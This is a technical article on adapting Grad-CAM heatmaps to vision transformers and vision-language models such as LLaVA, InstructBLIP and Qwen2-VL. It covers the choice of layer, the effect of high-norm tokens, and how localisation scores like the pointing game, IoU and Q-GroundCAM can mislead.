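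$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_{i,k}} = 0 \ \text{ for every patch } i,\qquad \alpha_k^{\mathrm{patch}} = 0,\qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$$

The *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* guide for the MMPretrain software library tells users not to target the output of the last attention block, because the resulting map is blank whatever the image contains.

Moving back a step or two within the block doesn't help, because every operation after self-attention treats each token separately. The patch rows of the head output, the second normalisation output and the feed-forward output therefore have no path to the CLS token either. Of the six tensors in the last block, only the first normalisation output and the CLS row of the attention matrix still connect the patches to the score.

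The connection is the last attention operation. For one head, the CLS token receives

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is token $j$ after the first normalisation, $v_j$ is its value vector and $a_j$ is the attention that the CLS token pays to it. A change in $x_j$ changes $v_j$, and it also changes the key that helps to set $a_j$. Either change can affect the score, so the gradient at the patch is generally not zero. MMPretrain's example for ViT targets exactly this tensor, under the name `layers.11.ln1` because the software counts the blocks from zero. The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial uses the output of the second-to-last block, which holds the same tokens just before normalisation.

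Taking the weights from the CLS gradient also avoids a blank map, even at the final output, but the map then has a different meaning. If a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ reads the CLS token after a final normalisation, the CLS gradient is $w_c$ and the map at patch $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_c \cdot z_i)$. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) computes this weighted sum directly from the classifier's weights and calls it Token-CAM. The value at patch $i$ measures how strongly the classifier would respond if it read that patch instead of the CLS token. The map might outline a dog well, but the tokens it highlights have no effect on the "dog" score at that point in the network.

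Those tokens may also be poor features. *GalLoP* (2024), a method for adapting CLIP, describes CLIP's patch features after the last block as low-quality because only the CLS token receives a training signal. Cheng (2025) makes the same point about classifiers. *GalLoP* therefore takes the patch tokens from the second-to-last block and passes them through the last block with the attention step switched off, so that each patch keeps its own value vector.

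### What averaging does to attention

The first normalisation output of the last block is the standard recommendation, but averaging the gradients there has a side effect. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to $o$. Through the values, the gradient at patch $j$ is $a_j W_V^\top g$, which is large where the CLS token pays a lot of attention. Averaged over the patches, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_j a_j\Big) W_V^\top g$$

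If the CLS token pays little attention to itself, the attention weights $a_i$ on the patches sum to nearly one, however the attention is spread over the image. Multiplying Grad-CAM's channel weights by the patch tokens gives a map proportional to $g \cdot v_i$, which does not contain $a_i$. The gradients through the keys do depend on where the attention goes, but they nearly cancel when averaged over the patches, because extra attention to one patch reduces the attention to the others.

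For example, suppose a head has two patches, and the CLS token's attention weights are 0.8 on the dog and 0.2 on the grass. Suppose also that $g \cdot v$ is 1 for the dog and 2 for the grass. The dog contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the grass 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The Grad-CAM map is 0.5 at the dog and 1 at the grass, so the grass has twice the dog's value even though it contributed half as much.

Grad-CAM on the CLS row of the attention matrix gives 1.2 for the dog and 0.3 for the grass. The order is right, but the gap is too large because this version averages the values and keeps the attention. Complete reversals could be uncommon in trained models, since they have many heads and attention may tend to go to patches with useful values, but the formula doesn't rule them out.

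A method can avoid this loss by keeping a separate gradient for each patch. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the token activations in the final block and uses it to scale each token's attention by that token's relevance to the class. In the two-patch example, multiplying each patch's activation by its own gradient through the values gives the actual contributions, 0.8 and 0.4.

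Any map from the last block also misses information that the CLS token gathered in earlier blocks. If the token picked up most of its information about the dog in block 8, that information is already in the token by block 12, and the software discards the CLS token before drawing the grid. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) points out that the skip connections in each block connect the classifier directly to the attention in every block. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) computes the gradient with respect to the attention maps in each layer, uses that gradient itself as the map, and combines the results from all the layers. This removes the need to choose a layer, but the map no longer corresponds to a single point in the network.

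### Encoders without a CLS token

Some encoders average their patch tokens instead of using a CLS token. If a linear classifier reads the average, then

$$y = w_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = \frac{w_c}{N}$$

Every patch gets the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information, and Grad-CAM at the final output matches the original CAM except for the ReLU and a constant. The final output is therefore the right choice here. The pytorch-grad-cam tutorial targets the final normalisation layer for Swin, a transformer of this kind. Swin's grid is coarser than that of ViT-B/16, with each square covering 32 × 32 pixels.

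Lin and colleagues in effect turned CLIP into an encoder of this kind by replacing its CLS output with the average of the patch tokens. They suggest that the CLS token concentrates on the patches that contribute most to it, whereas the average weights all patches equally, which makes one class less likely to dominate. They also compared CLIP's transformer with its convolutional version and found that the convolutional version's maps tended to cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

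### LLaVA and the unused last block

In models that write text, the decoder usually receives the patch tokens themselves, so the final output doesn't have the zero-gradient problem. But the decoder may not use the encoder's last block at all. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, tested features from before and after the last layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 90.92% with features from before the last layer and 89.96% with features from after it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* suggests that the last layer may mainly capture global and abstract properties, and the layer before it local details. The lack of a training signal for CLIP's final patch tokens could also explain the difference.

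LLaVA-1.5 uses the earlier features too. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models*, reproduced the model with features from layer 23 of 24. In Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, the default configuration is similar to that of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and sets the feature layer to −2, the second from the end.

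The decoder's output therefore doesn't depend on block 24. No gradient flows from the decoder's "dog" logit to a Grad-CAM hook on that block's output, so the software returns either an error or nothing. The last usable tensor is the output of block 23. Shukla and Kira describe their maps as coming from the final-layer visual features of the vision encoder. For LLaVA-1.5, that can only mean the last features the decoder uses.

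LLaVA also reverses which kind of weights works. Hugging Face's default LLaVA configuration uses 576 image tokens, one for each of the 24 × 24 patches in a 336-pixel image, so the CLS token is left out. At the output of block 23, only the patch tokens have gradients, so the CLS gradient gives a blank map and the patch average works. Code written for a classifier can therefore fail on LLaVA even if it targets the right block. All the tensors inside block 23 are also usable, because every patch's output reaches the decoder. The projection after the encoder processes each token separately, so its output keeps the same grid and could also be used.

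Training a vision-language model on features from a different encoder layer produces a different model. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained five versions of LLaVA-1.5, each on features from one layer, and tested them on 18 benchmarks, scaling the scores so that the best version on each benchmark got 1.

| Layer read by the decoder | Average score | Accuracy on POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.76 | 78.8 |
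| 12 | 0.91 | 85.4 |
| 18 | 0.97 | 87.7 |
| 23 | 0.98 | 86.9 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 86.9 |

Layer 23 was best overall, but layer 18 did slightly better on POPE's questions about objects, and layer 12 was best on tasks that require fine detail. The ranking of the last two layers isn't stable. On the ScienceQA questions with images, the version that used layer 24 scored 78.8 and the one that used layer 23 scored 67.1. Layer 23 did better in the original LLaVA experiment, where the researchers had trained the model on ScienceQA itself.

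Li, Zheng and colleagues also gave the decoder features from two layers. Adding layer 18 to layer 23 improved the average by 4.68%, but adding layer 24 improved it by only 0.62%, because its features were very similar to those of layer 23. In a model that uses layers 18 and 23, a map from block 23 misses whatever reaches the decoder directly from block 18. A map from block 18 covers both the direct route and the route through block 23, but it comes from less processed features.

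### Q-Formers and merged tokens

InstructBLIP places a Q-Former between the encoder and the decoder. The Q-Former is a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query tokens, which collect information from the image tokens through cross-attention. According to Wall and colleagues' analysis of cross-attention in general, the normalised image tokens that enter the operation have one row per patch and the attention matrix has one column per patch, but every later tensor has one row per query. Arranging the 32 query outputs in a rectangle would therefore produce a picture whose squares do not correspond to locations in the photograph.

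A researcher can still trace the "dog" logit back through the Q-Former to the image tokens, which all receive gradients because they supply keys and values. But each query's attention to the image tokens sums to one, so averaging the gradients over these tokens removes almost all information about which patches the queries drew on, as it does with the CLS token. The attention matrix preserves this information, with a separate map for each query and head. In InstructBLIP, the instruction text also enters the Q-Former, so the same photograph can produce different query outputs for different prompts.

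Qwen2-VL has no CLS token. After its encoder, it joins the vectors from each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring patches and passes them through a small network that merges them into one token. A 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches has a 16 × 16 grid before merging and an 8 × 8 grid after it. Grad-CAM can use the final block's output because all of its patch tokens go into the merger, and this output gives a finer map than the merged tokens.

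Merging complicates Grad-CAM in two ways. First, the published code lists the four patches of each group one after another, whereas ViT lists patches row by row across the whole image. Software written for ViT's order will scramble the map, though the result may still look plausible. Second, the merging network has separate weights for each of the four positions in a group. The same channel can therefore raise the "dog" logit in a top-left patch and lower it in a bottom-right one, and Grad-CAM's average over all patches mixes these opposite effects.

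### High-norm tokens on empty background

A Grad-CAM map sometimes highlights a patch of blank sky. One possible reason is that a few patch tokens have unusually large norms, meaning that their vectors are unusually long. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported such tokens in several large vision transformers. In DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as ordinary tokens and appeared mostly in uniform areas, where patches closely resembled their neighbours.

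Darcet and colleagues tested what information the outliers contained by training linear models on single tokens. A model predicting a token's position in the image was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but much better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier given one randomly chosen outlier token reached 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% with a normal token. The researchers conclude that the encoder reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

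One way an outlier token can affect a Grad-CAM map is through the length of its vector. If two tokens point in the same direction and one is ten times as long, its value in the weighted sum is ten times as high. Suppose a dog's patches have a value of 1 and an outlier in the sky has a value of 10. Rescaling the map from 0–10 to 0–1 leaves the dog at 0.1, which is barely visible. Block outputs are more exposed to this problem than normalisation outputs, because layer normalisation brings all tokens to a similar length.

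Normalisation doesn't help if the model uses the information in the outlier. Suppose a token in the sky stores a summary of the image that includes the dog, and the CLS token or the decoder uses it. Heat on that token correctly reflects its effect on the word "dog", but the information came from the dog's pixels. A reader who takes the map literally would wrongly conclude that the word isn't grounded. Plotting the norm of each patch token next to the heatmap is an easy way to detect such cases.

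Outliers don't occur in every model. Darcet and colleagues found none in the original DINO, and in DINOv2 only the three largest sizes developed them, about a third of the way through training. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, had them in its base and large sizes. LLaVA's encoder is also a large CLIP model, so it is reasonable to check it for outliers.

Their remedy is to add a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch and that the model discards at the output. DINOv2, OpenCLIP and a supervised classier all lost their high-norm patch tokens when trained with registers. But removing these outliers didn't always make objects easier to find. The researchers ran LOST, a method that finds objects from an encoder's features without labels, on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Registers raised its score from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8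 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP. None of these tests used Grad-CAM, so they don't show how much registers would improve its maps, especially for CLIP. The software also has to drop the registers before it builds the grid.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by tracing the high norms to particular neurons and editing their activations while the model runs, to imitate the effect of registers. This is useful for explaining an existing model, but the edited model is not quite the one that produced the original caption. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the phenomenon across architectures and counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers by that definition, so the paper compares the similarity distributions of the outlier tokens and the rest to check whether they behave differently.

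### What researchers report

To see how much these choices matter, Wall and colleagues drew maps from every block of a ViT-B/16 for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model had classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost like a negative of the expected result. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last block, where maps with patch-averaged weights could be nearly blank. The results can therefore differ widely for the same model, image and class, but one photograph isn't enough to determine which choice is best, and a plausible map may not be a faithful one.

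By one estimate, this one model allows well over 100 maps. Twelve blocks, with six tensors per block and two kinds of weights, give 144 maps, and plotting the raw attention in each block adds 12 more. If a researcher tries several and publishes the most convincing one, readers can't see that choice unless the paper names the tensor.

Most papers don't explain how they adapted the method. Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 and narrowed the results to about 550 papers available from major computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*. Of these, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Wall and colleagues sorted these 175 by the basis each paper gave for the method.

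| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the adaptation or cited a source for it | 26 |
| Cited a relevant adaptation but didn't state that they used it | 18 |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 |
| Cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

A map may be correct even if the paper doesn't explain it fully, and the paper's published code may supply the missing details. The search also covered a limited set of venues. But 54 of the 175 papers applied the method to vision-language models, which require further choices about the target score and the connection to the decoder.

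Of the 26 papers with a stated basis, 13 each introduced a distinct adaptation and the other 13 each adopted one of those. Eight of the adopters took theirs from ALBEF, an image-text model with cross-attention between words and patches. No other paper in the audit adopted nine of the adaptations. Six adaptations use token features and seven use attention maps, so even the researchers who developed them disagree about what should replace the convolutional activations. For five of the adaptations, the papers don't specify exactly where in the block the activations come from.

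The ambiguity also affects comparisons between explanation methods. Chefer and colleagues, whose 2021 method for explaining transformers was the second most adopted in the audit, compared it with a version of Grad-CAM based on the CLS token in the last attention layer. They called this version "the best way we found" to apply Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues note that such a comparison tests one version of Grad-CAM, so a poor result doesn't show how a map from another tensor would perform.

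## Turning the map into a grounding score

Researchers can't compare thousands of heatmaps by eye, so they reduce each map to a number, usually by comparing it with a box or mask that a person drew around the named concept. Papers often call this number a grounding score, although it measures only localisation accuracy.

### Four scores for one map

Suppose a map for "dog" has a 4 × 4 grid and the dog's box covers the four cells at the top left, in bold:

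$$L=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{1.0}&\mathbf{0.6}&0.2&0\\ \mathbf{0.8}&\mathbf{0.7}&0.1&0\\ 0.2&0.1&0&0.6\\ 0&0&0.1&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Most of the heat is on the dog, but there is a second warm patch at the lower right.

The simplest score is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the object. Here the peak of 1.0 is inside the box, so the map scores a hit. Accuracy is the proportion of hits, which the original version computes for each category and then averages. The test needs no threshold and very little processing, which helps when comparing methods whose maps look different. But only the peak counts. The patch at the lower right could rise to 0.99 without changing the result, and the map doesn't have to cover the whole dog.

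Thresholded IoU compares regions. Every cell at or above a threshold τ counts as hot, and the score is the IoU of the hot region and the box B:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau)=\frac{|\{L\ge\tau\}\cap B|}{|\{L\ge\tau\}\cup B|}$$

At a threshold of 0.15, eight cells are hot, including all four in the box, so the IoU is 4/8 = 0.50. At 0.5, six cells are hot and the IoU is 4/6 = 0.67. At 0.65, the stray patch disappears, but so does one of the dog's cells, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. A map scores well if its hot region has the right size and shape, regardless of how the values vary within it.

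Many papers add a second threshold and count a result as correct only if the IoU reaches 50%. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that an IoU of 49.9% and one of 1% then both count as zero. For CUB, a set of bird photographs, it contrasts a reported accuracy of 98.45% under this rule with an IoU of 73.12%.

Soft IoU avoids the first threshold by using the heat values themselves. With B equal to 1 inside the box and 0 outside, the usual formula is

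$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{soft}}=\frac{\sum LB}{\sum L+\sum B-\sum LB}=\frac{3.1}{5.0+4-3.1}=0.53$$

This score falls when the dog's cells are warm but not fully hot. Removing all the heat outside the box would raise it only to 0.78, and halving every value in the map would lower it to 0.31 without changing the pattern. *Attention IoU* (2025) proposes a version that doesn't depend on the scale of the values and can compare two heatmaps.

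The share of heat inside the box is the sum of the values inside it divided by the sum of all the values. *Score-CAM* (2019) calls this the energy-based pointing game. In the example, the share is 3.1/5.0 = 0.62, compared with 0.25 for a uniform map. Heat anywhere outside the box lowers the share. Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change it, but adding a constant does. If every cell were 0.2 higher, the share would drop to 0.48, so the result can depend on whether the software subtracts the minimum first.

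Three other maps with the same box show how far the scores can disagree.

| Map | Pointing game | IoU at 0.5 | Soft IoU | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | Hit | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 in one cell of the box, 0 elsewhere | Hit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 throughout the box, 1.0 in one cell beside it, 0 elsewhere | Miss | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 everywhere | Tie | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

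A map meant to outline an object should cover all of it, and IoU measures that coverage. But a map that covers only part of the object may still be faithful, as with CLIP's maps for "person". For a grounding claim, the share of heat inside the object is probably the better score, since it doesn't penalise a small hot region in the right place.

### Q-GroundCAM

*Q-GroundCAM* (Rajabi and Košecká, 2024) is the fullest attempt to build such scores for vision-language models. Rajabi and Košecká object to the pointing game for two reasons. First, a map can have several equally high peaks, some inside the box and some outside, and the test must then pick one at random. One of their maps has three peaks of 1.0, with one inside the box, one outside and one on its border. Second, the test ignores how much heat falls outside the box. Their maps for "his daughter" from four models all count as hits,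 although some have far more heat outside the box than others.

To measure how often the first problem occurs, they find the local peaks above 0.7, discard any within 50 pixels of a higher one, and count the cases where some of the tied top peaks are inside the box and others are outside. For BLIP-large, the larger of the two BLIP models they tested, this happened with 965 of 14,481 phrases, or 6.7%.

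They also compute soft IoU, thresholded IoU and the Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. On any single map, Dice is a fixed function of IoU, so it adds little independent evidence.

Their inside/outside ratio is meant to capture stray heat. With $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ as the total heat inside and outside the box, they take the logarithm of the ratio and pass it through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The two steps cancel:

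$$\mathrm{Sigmoid}\left(\log\frac{S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{out}}}\right)=\frac{1}{1+S_{\text{out}}/S_{\text{in}}}=\frac{S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{in}}+S_{\text{out}}}$$

The metric therefore equals the share of heat inside the box. In the example, the ratio is 3.1/1.9 = 1.63, its natural logarithm is 0.49, and the sigmoid of 0.49 is again 0.62.

The last metric penalises heat in proportion to its distance from the box. Rajabi and Košecká multiply each value outside the box by that distance, add up the results and divide by the total heat. The same sigmoid and logarithm turn the result, x, into x/(1 + x). With distances counted in cells, the example gives x = 0.64 and a penalty of 0.39. But their formula uses pixel coordinates, and if each cell is 56 pixels wide, x is about 26 and the penalty is 0.96. Almost any stray heat then brings the penalty close to its maximum. In their results, the soft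 version of this penalty ranges only from 0.81 to 0.98. They attribute its strictness to noise in the maps and prefer a version with a threshold, but the use of pixels probably explains much of the strictness.

They tested two sizes of BLIP, a convolutional version of CLIP, and ALBEF-AMC, a version of the image-text model ALBEF that its developers fine-tuned with human-drawn boxes. The phrases came from three datasets:

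- Flickr30K Entities links phrases in captions to boxes.
- RefCOCO+ contains descriptions of particular objects, such as "plastic cup with just ice".
- SpatialSense contains spatial relations, such as "wifi router to the right of television". Rajabi and Košecká tested the full phrase and each object's name separately. For the full phrase they used only the router's box, so heat on the television counted as stray even though the phrase mentions it.

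On Flickr30K Entities, the best model depends on the metric.

| Model | Soft IoU | IoU at 0.5 | Share of heat inside | Pointing accuracy (%) | Conflicting tied peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 60.08 | 317 |
| BLIP-large | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 71.43 | 965 |
| CLIP | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 75.41 | 0 |
| ALBEF-AMC | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 87.69 | 10 |

CLIP leads on both kinds of IoU, while ALBEF-AMC leads on pointing accuracy and the share of heat inside the box. CLIP's peak lands in the box 15 percentage points more often than BLIP-base's, but its share of heat inside is only 0.01 higher than BLIP-base's and no higher than BLIP-large's. The tied peaks could move BLIP-large's pointing accuracy by up to 6.7 points, which is more than its 4.0-point gap behind CLIP. The rankings differ even more on one of the two RefCOCO+ test sets, where CLIP has the highest soft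 IoU (0.17) but the lowest share of heat inside (0.34) and the lowest pointing accuracy (63.36%).

Rajabi and Košecká recommend the inside/outside ratio as a standalone metric, partly because it correlates strongly with pointing accuracy. Given these figures, both the ratio and pointing accuracy seem worth reporting.

### Model and mapping method together

Differences between models in the table may also come from the methods used to map them. For CLIP, Rajabi and Košecká used a method that Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) developed in *gScoreCAM* for CLIP's convolutional encoder. It selects the 300 channels with the largest average gradients from the 3,072 in the last convolutional layer. It then masks the photograph with each channel, runs CLIP on the masked image and weights the channel by the resulting score. Unlike Grad-CAM, it uses gradients only to select the channels, not to weight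 them.

The choice of mapping method makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues used gScoreCAM and ordinary Grad-CAM to map the same layer of the same CLIP model on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and drew boxes from the maps. The boxes were correct for 20.83% of objects with gScoreCAM and 11.59% with Grad-CAM. CLIP's lead on IoU may therefore be due in large part to the mapping method.

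ALBEF maps usually come from the model's cross-attention, an approach that Wall and colleagues classify as a separate branch of Grad-CAM. *Align before Fuse* (2021), which introduced ALBEF, compared maps from two layers on the same RefCOCO+ test set. Maps from the third layer of the module that combines text and image reached 65.89% accuracy, and maps from the last layer of the vision encoder reached 60.09%. The two sets of maps also used different target scores, so the layer may not account for the whole gap.

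*Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) compared BLIP's grounding accuracy across 12 cross-attention layers and chose layer 7. Rajabi and Košecká don't state which BLIP layer they used.

ALBEF-AMC also has an advantage because its fine-tuning directly increased the heat inside the boxes and reduced it outside them, which is almost exactly what the inside/outside ratio measures. Rajabi and Košecká conclude that box supervision matters more than larger models and datasets. Their results are consistent with box training moving the heat into the boxes, but they didn't test ALBEF without that training, so they can't isolate its effect. The results also don't show that the model's answers depend more on the objects. Fine-tuning can also shape the maps without boxes. *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (2023) fine-tunes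 ALBEF to produce similar maps for paraphrases of the same text.

### Choosing the threshold

Rajabi and Košecká applied a threshold of 0.5 to all four models. On Flickr30K Entities, BLIP's IoU is lower at that threshold than in the soft version, and CLIP's is higher. A shared threshold can give one model a better score because its heatmap is more spread out.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed how misleading this can be. In weakly supervised localisation, researchers train a classifier on image labels alone and then use its maps to find objects. After CAM appeared in 2016, papers reported steady progress. On CUB, for instance, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a test that requires both the right label and an accurate bounding box.

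Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five later methods on three networks and three datasets. They tuned every method on the same small set of images with boxes or masks, and scored each at its own best threshold. CAM averaged 63.8, and the best of the later methods averaged 64.0.

Part of the earlier progress had come from the thresholds. CAM's heat tended to concentrate on a small part of the object, such as a duck's face, and some later methods spread it over the body. At a fixed threshold, the wider map gives a bigger and apparently better box, but lowering CAM's threshold can give a similar one. A journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), describes the best thresholds as "vastly different" across datasets and network designs. The experiments used convolutional networks, but the same problem can arise with any map thresholded at a fixed value.

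Choe and colleagues proposed two scores that don't depend on a preset threshold. For masks, the score is the area under the curve of precision (the proportion of hot pixels that lie on the object) against recall (the proportion of the object that is hot) as the threshold falls. If we treat the box in the 4 × 4 example as a mask, precision stays at 1 as the first three of the dog's four cells become hot. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 adds the fourth cell but also the two stray cells, which reduces precision to 0.67. The score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.92.

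For boxes, they draw the tightest box around the largest hot region, count it as correct if its IoU with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5, and report accuracy at the heat threshold that works best over the whole dataset. This procedure can miss stray heat. At a heat threshold of 0.5, the largest hot region in the example fits the dog's box exactly, so the IoU is 1.0 and the patch at the lower right has no effect. At 0.15, the drawn box grows to 3 × 3 cells and the IoU falls to 0.44. The journal version uses the best match among all hot regions, which helps with small objects, but a map with many separate patches can get full credit if one of them fits.

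No threshold recovers the dog's four cells exactly, because one of them has the same value as the stray patch. Choe and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a map shows, for each patch, the true probability of the label given that patch. A threshold can separate the object from the background only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the label as any part of the background. If water is a stronger sign of a duck than the duck's feet are, no threshold can keep the feet and remove the water.

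Otsu's method, which Chen and colleagues used on COCO, avoids tuning by choosing the threshold for each image that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. *gScoreCAM* (2022) compares it with a single tuned threshold in an appendix and calls the difference trivial. For Grad-CAM, accuracy was 11.56% with Otsu's method and 11.95% with the tuned threshold. But the choice reverses the order of the two best methods. gScoreCAM scores higher than Score-CAM with Otsu's method (20.83% vs. 20.43%) and lower with the tuned threshold (20.27% vs. 20.74%). A difference of half a point between mapping methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

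Tuning also requires human-drawn boxes or masks. Choe and colleagues found that a simple model trained directly on the annotated tuning images averaged 75.7, almost 12 points above the best map, so training a detector is the better choice when the only goal is to locate an object.

### Box size, central objects and coarse grids

A uniform map's share of heat inside the box equals the fraction of the image that the box covers. That fraction was 0.25 in the example, but objects in COCO cover 4.9% of the image on average, according to the gScoreCAM appendix. A share of 0.44 would be excellent for a typical COCO object but worse than chance for a dog that fills half the picture. *Score-CAM* reports an average share of 48.1% for Grad-CAM on 500 ImageNet photographs, after excluding images where the object filled more than half the frame. A uniform map could score up to 50% on such an image, so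 the average is hard to interpret without the box sizes. Dividing the share by the box's fraction of the image accounts for box size. The example map puts 0.62/0.25 ≈ 2.5 times as much heat in the box as a uniform map would.

Position matters too, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and 27.7% on COCO. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method tested in the same paper, scored slightly lower on PASCAL with one of the networks, at 68.1%. On a harder subset, where the object covered less than a quarter of the image and another category was present, the centre point's score fell to 42.6% on PASCAL and 19.4% on COCO.

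On Flickr30K Entities, *Learning Unsupervised Visual Grounding Through Semantic Self-Supervision* (2018) reports 49.20% for the centre point and 27.24% for a random cell of a 7 × 7 grid. The 60.08% that Rajabi and Košecká report for BLIP-base is only 10.88 points above the centre-point score. This comparison is rough because they used a merged version of the dataset, but they report no baseline of their own.

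Choe and colleagues used a heatmap with a single blob at the centre of the image as their baseline. It scored 52.5% on ImageNet, where CAM averaged 63.5%. On CUB, where the bird is usually near the middle, about two-thirds of the models trained with randomly chosen settings scored below this baseline.

Averages over a dataset can also hide large differences between concepts. In the 2018 study, pointing accuracy was close to 70% for "suitcase", "airplanes" and "breakfast" but below 5% for "screw", "socket" and "doorknob". Accuracy rose strongly with the average size of the concept's box. Boxes are easier to hit than masks because they include background, such as whatever is visible through a bicycle's frame. On the ReferIt dataset, which has both, a random cell scored 24.30% with boxes and 16.48% with masks.

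Coarse grids limit the scores of small objects. An average COCO object covers about seven cells of the 12 × 12 grid in the CLIP model that Rajabi and Košecká used, but only two or three cells of the 7 × 7 grid in CLIP's ViT-B/32. If an object is the size and shape of one cell but is centered on the corner where four cells meet, a map drawn in blocks can reach an IoU of at most 0.25, when all four cells are hot. Smooth interpolation changes the outline of the hot region but adds no information about where the object is.

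The pointing game has a similar difficulty, because a whole cell has to stand for one point. The 2018 study used the centre of the hottest cell, so the point would miss a doorknob in the corner of that cell. The original pointing game added a margin of 15 pixels around each object, partly to be fair to CAM, whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side.

Scoring software can also inflate the scores of coarse maps. If each cell of a 14 × 14 map becomes a block of 16 × 16 pixels, at least 256 pixels tie for the maximum. Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels falls on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaced this rule with a single pixel drawn at random from the tied ones. The change removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, which give every pixel in an image segment the same value. Averaging every map over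 the same 16-pixel grid brought the scores of the leading methods closer together.

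## How accurately the maps locate named concepts

In published studies, the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map falls on the named object about 18% to 91% of the time. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the low figure, for CLIP on ImageNet photographs. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the high one, for tumours in lung scans. The two studies differ in the model, the task and the kind of object, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Comparisons within a single study, on the same images, are more informative.

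### Convolutional classifiers on photographs

Selvaraju and colleagues measured localisation on ImageNet in 2016. For each label the classifier predicted, they computed a map with that label's logit as the target score, kept the part above 15% of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region. A prediction counted as correct only if both the label and the box were right, so the error rate combines classification and localisation errors. To separate the two, the last column gives the proportion of correctly labelled images that also had a correct box.

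| Network and method | Wrong label (%) | Wrong label or box (%) | Correct boxes among correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 30.38 | 56.51 | 62.5 |
| VGG-16 retrained for CAM | 33.40 | 57.20 | 64.3 |
| GoogLeNet, Grad-CAM | 31.9 | 60.09 | 58.6 |
| AlexNet, Grad-CAM | 44.2 | 68.3 | 56.8 |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM has a lower combined error than CAM because the retraining that CAM needs made the network a worse classifier. When the label was right, CAM's boxes were right slightly more often (last column), so Grad-CAM's maps don't fit the objects any better. Roughly four in ten of Grad-CAM's boxes were wrong even in those cases. An older method, c-MWP, did much worse, with combined errors of 70.92% on VGG-16 and 92.6% on AlexNet.

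Checking a caption also requires knowing what the map looks like when the named object is absent. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with a version of the pointing game. They took a GoogLeNet trained on COCO, made a map for each of its top five predictions, and rejected a prediction if the map's peak was below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%, but each score combines objects correctly located with absent objects correctly rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues note that c-MWP highlighted arbitrary regions for absent objects, while Grad-CAM typically didn't. The test needs the raw heat values, because min-max normalisation gives every map a peak of 1.

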